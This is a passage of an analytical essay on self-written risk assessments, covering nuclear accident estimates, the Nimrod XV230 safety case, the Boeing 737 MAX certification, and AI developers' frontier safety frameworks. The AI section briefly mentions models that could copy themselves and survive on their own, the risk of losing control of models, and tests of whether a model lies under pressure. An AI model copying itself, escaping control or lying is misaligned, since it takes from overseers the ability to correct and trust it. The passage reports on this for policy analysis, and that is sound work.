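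Several statisticians have done this more carefully. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, used Bayesian methods, which start from a prior opinion and adjust it to fit the evidence. He concluded that the record rules out the industry's calculated frequencies with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied between regions and improved over time. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents. They warned that more than one further melt could happen within a decade. None happened in the first nine years, but with about 440 reactors running, their rate gives a 34% chance of no melts in that time.

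Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette found more improvement in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), which used a larger set of events, including many without a core melt, and measured them by cost. Events costing at least $20 million became much less frequent after Chernobyl, but Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. In the distribution that fitted the data, accidents at least 100 times as costly are only about 10 to 16 times rarer. The average loss so far is therefore a poor guide to the future average, because one new accident can exceed everything before it. They estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, not counting any safety improvements made in response to Fukushima.

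The industry replies that these studies pool reactors that have little in common. Nobody will build another RBMK, and Fukushima's reactors dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Areva, a French manufacturer, told a British regulator that its new EPR design would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million reactor-years. No EPR was running in 2011, so the old accidents can't directly refute that figure, and the decline that Wheatley and colleagues found after Chernobyl suggests that designs and operators improve. But no operating record can support the figure either, because confirming it with 95% confidence would take almost 5 million reactor-years without an accident, about 240 times the total for all the world's reactors so far. Areva's claim depends entirely on the kind of calculation that the pooled record contradicts for older plants.

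### Downer's argument

Downer thinks that excluding old reactors from the count is part of a wider habit. After each disaster, experts and journalists explain why it should not count against the calculations that had made it seem impossible, so people go on trusting the calculations. He calls this disowning the accident and finds four versions of it.

One defence of the risk assessment is to deny that it failed. In March 2011 the American Nuclear Society suggested that Fukushima could be seen as a "success", given a natural disaster that its designers had never considered. Downer answers that choosing which waves to plan for is part of the assessment, so even if the engineers built correctly for a 6-metre wave, whoever chose that height assessed the risk wrongly.

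Others say that the failed plant was unlike the rest. Three years before Chernobyl, the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that the RBMK's design made a meltdown like Three Mile Island's "practically impossible". After the Chernobyl reactor exploded, Western officials called it a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one. Fukushima was then described as a Japanese accident, although its reactors were an American design still in use at 23 plants in the United States, where regulators had repeatedly reviewed and approved it.

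Blaming people who broke the rules has the same effect, as it did when Soviet officials blamed Chernobyl's operators. Downer accepts that there was misconduct at Fukushima, but people break rules in every large organisation, and rules never cover every situation. An assessment that puts the risk at one in a million by assuming everyone follows the rules leaves out rule-breaking, which is much more likely than the failures it counts.

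The last defence is that the error was real but experts have since fixed it. Regulators around the world reviewed their tsunami and flood calculations after 2011. Downer doubts that the reviews changed enough, and notes that the NRC soon licensed two reactors in Georgia, over its chairman's dissent, without a binding commitment to its own post-Fukushima changes. More fundamentally, the next accident may have a different cause. Downer cites an NRC engineer's claim that the failure of a dam above the Oconee plant in South Carolina would almost certainly cause a meltdown there, and was hundreds of times more probable than the tsunami in Japan.

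Downer's argument explains well why the 1 in 100,000 figure survived two accidents that should have cast doubt on it. But if every explanation of what was special about an accident counts as an excuse, no explanation can ever be right, and some reactors really are more dangerous than others. A useful test is whether the explanation could have identified the dangerous plants in advance. The National Academies compared five plants on the same coast. Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake, survived because its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. At Tokai, farther south, the owner had recently raised a wall around the seawater pumps in response to a newer tsunami study, and enough pumps kept working to cool the reactor. The test therefore favours the explanation that TEPCO ignored its tsunami estimate over the explanation that Fukushima was "a Japanese accident", since the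 plants that survived were also Japanese.

The 2008 calculation also complicates Downer's conclusion that nobody can calculate nuclear risks objectively and that the public should treat them as contestable judgements. Three years before the tsunami, TEPCO's engineers calculated a wave height close to the real one. They were partly lucky, since they had assumed a much smaller earthquake, but the estimate was good enough to act on. Downer could reply that an assessment is only as useful as the organisation that uses it, and that no PRA for Fukushima included the chance that managers would set a warning aside. In a companion paper, he cautions against seeing deception everywhere, because complex technical claims are often genuinely ambiguous. There was real ambiguity in 2008, and TEPCO resolved it in the way that let the reactors keep running.

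## Aircraft whose makers wrote the safety assessment: Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

In both the Nimrod and Boeing 737 MAX programmes, the manufacturer's safety assessment misjudged the fault that later destroyed the aircraft, and the people who should have checked the assessment accepted it. A fire brought down a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346.

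### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by Britain's military regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, divides a safety case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim might be that leaking fuel will not start a fire that destroys the aircraft. The evidence might be leak records, inspections and tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because fuel rarely leaks, insulation keeps it away from hot pipes, and the crew can put out any fire that does start. A reviewer can then challenge each step, perhaps by checking whether the insulation is intact. A safety case may include a PRA, but it doesn't have to give a numerical estimate of the risk.

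British regulators came to rely on safety cases because they could not write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with technology. Until 1974, workplace safety law mostly prescribed precautions for each industry, often after an accident. Parliament then set general goals and left companies to show how they would meet them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to rules that required safety cases for offshore installations. Cullen saw a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

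There are good reasons for the company that builds or runs a system to write its safety case. The company has the design data and the engineers, and it can still change the design if the argument fails, but it also chooses what the reviewer sees. OpenAI proposed safety cases for AI in 2026.

### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a military aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service, in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it had just refuelled in mid-air when a fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach. The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed from a tank, ran back along the outside of the aircraft, seeped into a bay and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. If so, every part had worked as designed, and studying how often parts break would not have revealed the danger.

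Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traced the fire to three design changes. Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

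BAE Systems, the successor to both companies, wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2004, so it was judging designs it had inherited. When it handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had settled how to deal with them, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had given its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete, and had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

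The customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the officials had signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

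Some of the statements in the safety case were simply false, as the Military Aviation Authority describes:

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
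| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 mechanics were finding about one leak a fortnight |

The estimate in the last row differs widely from everyday experience. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If the estimate applied to a whole aircraft, 26 leaks would take 26 million flying hours, equivalent to about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night for a year. If it applied to each coupling, the gap is smaller because an aircraft has many couplings, but the regulator still judged the figure far too optimistic.

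Any mechanic at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected these errors. But nobody there had helped write the safety case, and very few people knew it existed. The complete version was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people working on the safety case saw their task as writing down something they already knew. But much of that record predated the permanent refuelling equipment and the air force's heavier use of the fleet from the late 1990s. The record also included many fuel leaks, which staff had come to accept, an example of the normalisation of deviance. In November 2004, while the safety case was unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been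 a "wake up call".

The ministry's logistics organisation also had to cut costs by 20% between 2000 and 2006, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review. But Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and blamed its structure, culture and procedures instead.

The project team and QinetiQ seem to have been complacent, since they had nothing to gain from a fire and could have found the open hazards by reading the reports. BAE Systems concealed unfinished work, but Haddon-Cave did not find that anyone there knew the aircraft was likely to burn. *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes the company's response that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". This was strictly true, because most of the wreckage had disappeared,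 but it did not explain why 40% of the hazards were still open.

The government apologised to the families. By December 2009 it had accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including one for an independent regulator of military aviation, which became the Military Aviation Authority.

### The argument over safety cases

Haddon-Cave found the same faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long, obscure documents that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked compliance with procedure, but not whether the argument was right. He wanted safety cases to be short, written with the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes his list of faults in its guide for inspectors.

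He still considered the method "invaluable". Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a more basic objection. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defined a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. An engineer whose job is to write such an argument will tend to look for evidence that supports it and pass over the rest. She thought engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

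Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, the consultant Peter Wilkinson called this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence that safety cases do harm, because governments tend to require them in industries that are already dangerous. Britain introduced them offshore because of Piper Alpha, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 happened in American waters, where the law did not require them.

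Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three British defenders of safety cases, reply that some of the criticisms are easy to reject. But they concede that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases, which regulators had used for decades.

The Nimrod offers evidence for both sides of the argument over safety cases. Its safety case failed partly because nobody competent tried to refute it, a failure of review that the method's defenders also warn about. But the document also did the kind of harm Leveson had in mind. Anyone who believed it would have thought the bay had a fire suppression system, and would have had less reason to investigate the hot duct. Without the safety case, the ministry would at least have known that nobody had examined the hazard.

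### MCAS and the speed of a pilot's reaction

To have an airliner certified, by contrast, a manufacturer shows that it has followed a long list of rules and standards. Nobody has to write out the argument that an aircraft meeting them is safe. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby writes that committees presumably debate this argument when they write a standard, but generally do not record it. An assumption can therefore pass from one aircraft to the next without anyone having to defend it. On the 737 MAX, the important assumption was about how quickly a pilot would react.

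Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by tilting a surface on the tail, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down in level flight. MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilots corrected it.

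Certification rules limit how often a failure may happen according to how much harm it would do:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion, and never from a single fault |

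Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds, which was consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". If Boeing had used that rating, the acceptable failure rate would have been 10,000 times lower and the rules would have forbidden a design that depended on one sensor.

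Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development by extending it to lower speeds and allowing it to move the tail surface by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing's simulator tests did not reproduce the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so pilots faced an easier problem than they would in a real failure.

The four-second assumption may have been an honest mistake, since engineers across the industry made similar assumptions, and one slow response in a simulator does not show how a typical pilot would respond. Still, that response was a warning from the person best placed to give one. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, lists faulty assumptions about pilot response among the main causes of the crashes.

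### A million dollars an aircraft

The MAX appealed to airlines partly because pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to it after a short course on a computer. Simulator sessions would have taken pilots off their routes and cost the airlines money. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2017, the Indonesian airline Lion Air, which had ordered 201 of the aircraft, asked about simulator training, and Boeing staff talked it out of it.

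If the FAA had treated MCAS as a significant new system, it might have required the simulator sessions. Boeing therefore had a reason to describe MCAS as a minor extension of existing software. With the FAA's agreement, it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Most pilots had never heard of the system, although the four-second assumption depended on them reacting to it quickly.

The FAA also relied on Boeing's employees to check much of the design. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to approve work on its behalf, though the manufacturer still pays them and decides their promotions. The FAA uses this system because it has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's specialists often know more. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorised staff, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.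 Some authorised staff knew about the ten-second result, but investigators found no sign that they had told the FAA.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA's weak oversight resulted from regulatory capture. Delegation to manufacturers cannot fully explain it, because the FAA had used forms of delegation for decades while flying became much safer. The previous generation of 737s had one fatal crash in every 10 million flights, according to Boeing's data in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. With MCAS, though, delegation meant that the people who understood the system best worked for Boeing, which would lose money if the FAA took the system seriously.

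Boeing and the FAA both suggested after the crashes that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the regulations were flawed, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed in less than five months.

### Fifteen more crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, worked out what was wrong and told the crew to cut the power to the tail surface. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. A different crew flew the aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

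The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that told pilots how to respond but did not name MCAS. According to FlightGlobal, the agency finished a risk analysis on 3 December and estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft. The agency let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed all 157 people aboard.

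Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) describes the analysis as private, and the House committee released it only in December 2019. At a hearing that month, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft. Stephen Dickson, who had become head of the agency after the crashes, defended the decision. Aerospace America reported that the FAA had believed the emergency directive was sufficient.

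The estimate of 15 crashes covered a long period, so the risk over a few months was much smaller. If each of the 4,800 aircraft made 2,000 flights a year for 30 years, the fleet would make 288 million flights, and 15 crashes would mean one per 19 million flights. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service that winter, so at that rate the chance of a crash between 3 December and 10 March was only about 1%. Boeing was already working on new software, so an official could take the estimate as a reason both to fix the flaw and to let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

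The estimate also depended heavily on how many crews would respond correctly. According to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. At that success rate, fifteen crashes imply about 1,500 malfunctions. If one crew in ten had failed, the same malfunctions would have caused about 150 crashes.

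The assumption looks much too optimistic in hindsight. MCAS is known to have malfunctioned on three flights, two of which crashed. The Ethiopian crew were the only one to face a malfunction after the directive, and by the FAA's assumption they had a 1 in 100 chance of failing. They cut the power to the tail surface, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand. When the power was back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

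The MAX had suffered about two fatal accidents per million flights by the time regulators grounded it, according to unofficial data in ProgramBusiness. That is nearly 40 times the rate implied by the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes. A rate based on two accidents is only rough, but the FAA's estimate, though high enough to alarm Congress, was probably far too low.

The FAA correctly predicted that the flaw would cause more deaths, but it let the aircraft keep flying because it trusted its remedy. The assumption behind that remedy also lowered the agency's estimate of the risk. The FAA could have tested this assumption in a simulator, with ordinary airline crews and all the alarms sounding, before relying on it to protect passengers.

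### Boeing in court and the new rules

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and several other governments had done so. It allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and to act only once each time it detected a steep angle, and the FAA required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

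In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to suspend the prosecution. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed, and it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors tried only one of the two, Mark Forkner. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, and no court has convicted anyone else over the deception.

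The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, although he criticised the new agreement and many of the victims' families opposed it.

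Congress changed the certification law in December 2020 but kept delegated certification. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, and the FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf. The law also forbids managers to interfere with those employees and requires the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots respond. In 2019, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it allowed the company to issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

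## AI laboratories write their own risk rules, 2023 to 2025

Boeing could choose what to tell the FAA about MCAS, but it had to satisfy rules others had written. When AI developers began testing their models for catastrophic dangers, no such rules existed. The developers themselves decided which dangers to look for, how much danger called for stronger safeguards, and whether a model had passed.

AI laboratories publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit,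 in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. According to AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies would set thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the other eight signatories had not kept their promise. Two of the eight had published more limited documents. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a summary of existing practices from IBM and a framework from Samsung for AI on its devices. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

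### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Developers can test what a model is able to do, whereas they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often one will happen. These are some of the thresholds that METR quotes:

| Developer | Help with biological or chemical weapons | Automating AI research |
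|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| OpenAI ("High") | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

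Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the procedure in the most detail. Staff fully test a model if it improves on the last fully tested one by at least as much as a fourfold increase in training computation would, or after six months of smaller improvements. They work out how an attacker could use the model to do catastrophic harm and test whether it has the necessary skills. They test a version without safety training, because that training might hide the skills, and try to get as much out of it as a realistic attacker could. They also informally forecast how much the results will improve before the next full test. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold. Before the model is released, they share their decision with the board and an outside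 body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

If staff cannot show that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold, the company must treat the model as having reached it. NASA's managers did the reverse on the night before Challenger's last flight, when they asked engineers to prove that the launch was dangerous.

But the people who make the final decision also run the business. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a group of OpenAI's internal safety leaders reviews the tests and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. Anthropic promised to hire outside reviewers about once a year, but they would check only whether it had followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Haddon-Cave had criticised the auditors of British military safety cases for also checking only whether procedures were followed.

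### No probability of harm

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores depend on how SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, thinks companies should manage risk, and a company may do more or less in practice than it writes down. None of the twelve companies states what probability of serious harm it would accept, and this finding does not depend on how the criteria are weighted.

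Some companies define serious harm. For OpenAI it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

xAI also sets two numerical limits on its models' behaviour. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time in a test that puts it under pressure to lie. An outsider with access to the tests could check both. But neither limit gives the chance that the model will help somebody kill a hundred people.

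These judgements are hard to prove wrong because they don't include a probability. General Electric's 1 in 400 trillion and the NASA managers' 1 in 100,000 were bad estimates, and critics could show that because they were numbers. If a company says that a model's risk is acceptable, a year without a catastrophe is consistent with almost any meaning of "acceptable".

The developers have a respectable reason for not giving a probability. Anthropic wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough to say confidently even how large a margin to leave below a threshold. A company that published a probability anyway might be making it up, as Arthur Compton probably did with his figure of three in a million.

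Yet some executives gave probabilities in interviews. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and in 2025 he said 25%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" but gave no probability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the risk non-zero but declined to give a figure.

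A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 1 in 190 per year. That is more than 50 times the international limit on the yearly risk of severe core damage at an existing reactor, an accident that would do far less harm. The executives' figures are opinions without published analysis, and they cover the whole industry, including models that do not exist yet, so they can be consistent with a finding that a particular model is safe to release. But no framework states how much of the executives' 10% or 25% comes from the company's own models, or how far its safeguards reduce it. Unlike NASA's managers, who gave low figures, the heads of some AI companies give high figures in public, while their companies' official documents give none.

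### If a rival releases first

According to TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Executives who believe that could see a safety delay of a few months as fatal to the business. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies underinvest in safety because each one keeps the profit it makes by moving fast, while the benefits of caution mostly go to others. This is a theory about incentives, but clauses in two of the frameworks show competition affecting the safeguards themselves.

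In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected. OpenAI's conditions were that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

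A footnote in Anthropic's policy made a similar exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Mengesha welcomes the openness of this rule but thinks it relaxes the company's commitments.

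The argument behind both clauses is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If terrorists can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second model that provides the same instructions adds little danger. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each company's models could escape control separately. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one loses control of its models is 9.6%, even though each company can truthfully say that its own risk is small.

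American courts may not accept the argument either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case over a tugboat with no working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care even though most tugs carried no receiver, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

### Testing time and late system cards

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models. Testers had months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Days later, in its new framework, it described automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower expert reviews.

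The reported cut in testing time is plausible, but the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputed that its testing had become worse. Faster testing is not necessarily worse testing. Anthropic doubled the interval between full tests from three months to six because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve their methods. But if testers have too few days with a model, they are more likely to miss an ability it has than to find one it lacks.

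Developers report a model's tests and safety findings in a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the company's equivalent, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies defended themselves by classifying the release as one that did not yet need a report, much as reactor makers classified a failed shutdown as an event they did not need to design for. GPT-4.1 may have added little risk, but readers had no safety report to check that against.

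### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. The agreements also forbade signers to mention that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign.

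Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Its later policy bars non-disparagement clauses that would prevent staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

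In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

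The exit agreements discouraged the people best placed to compare the company's public assessments with its private ones from speaking up, though nobody has shown that the agreements hid a particular danger. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that eight of the twelve frameworks still contained little or nothing to encourage staff to speak up. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework without promising not to retaliate. Anthropic promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation.

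### Changing the rules and applying them

A developer that writes its own risk thresholds can also change them. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. It made this ability a "checkpoint" for further study, saying that the abilities it had first described would not need those safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would handle that risk through other policies. xAI promised in February 2025 to have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had replaced that promise with a statement that it might give outsiders unredacted documents.

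A company may move a threshold because the threshold has become inconvenient or because the company has learned that it was badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell which unless the company explains the change. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes and the reasons for them. The log covers the first three revisions, and the company also explained its 2026 rewrite, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

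The strongest evidence that a framework could restrain the company that wrote it came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it followed its rule and applied the safeguards. They included tighter security and filters to block help with the most dangerous weapons. Anthropic expected the security standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

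Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard no longer required protection against employees who could access the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic said that models at this level did not warrant such protection. That may be correct, and the remaining safeguards were still stricter than before. But the company made its own test easier just before it had to pass it, even though it accepted a burdensome result when the evidence was ambiguous.

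### The charge of exaggeration

Some critics believe that AI developers overstate the risk. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts them with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which he says always played down its risks. He argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that are already happening, and that this talk also makes the companies look like the only ones who can control their creations.

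He has some evidence. In March 2023 Musk and others signed a call for a moratorium on new models, but none of the executives who signed it observed one. That September the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation that year, saying that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for rules that would shut out open models. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta released open models.

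The motive is real, but the timing is weak evidence. Researchers worried about extinction from AI long before these companies had products to protect, and many who signed the same warning in 2023 were academics with no products to sell. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement is unlikely and suggests instead that executives noticed how well the story worked.

A company's leaders may overstate what AI might do in ten years, which attracts investors and attention, while its staff understate what the model it sells now can do. An executive's 25% estimate is therefore poor evidence that the company is honest about its current products.

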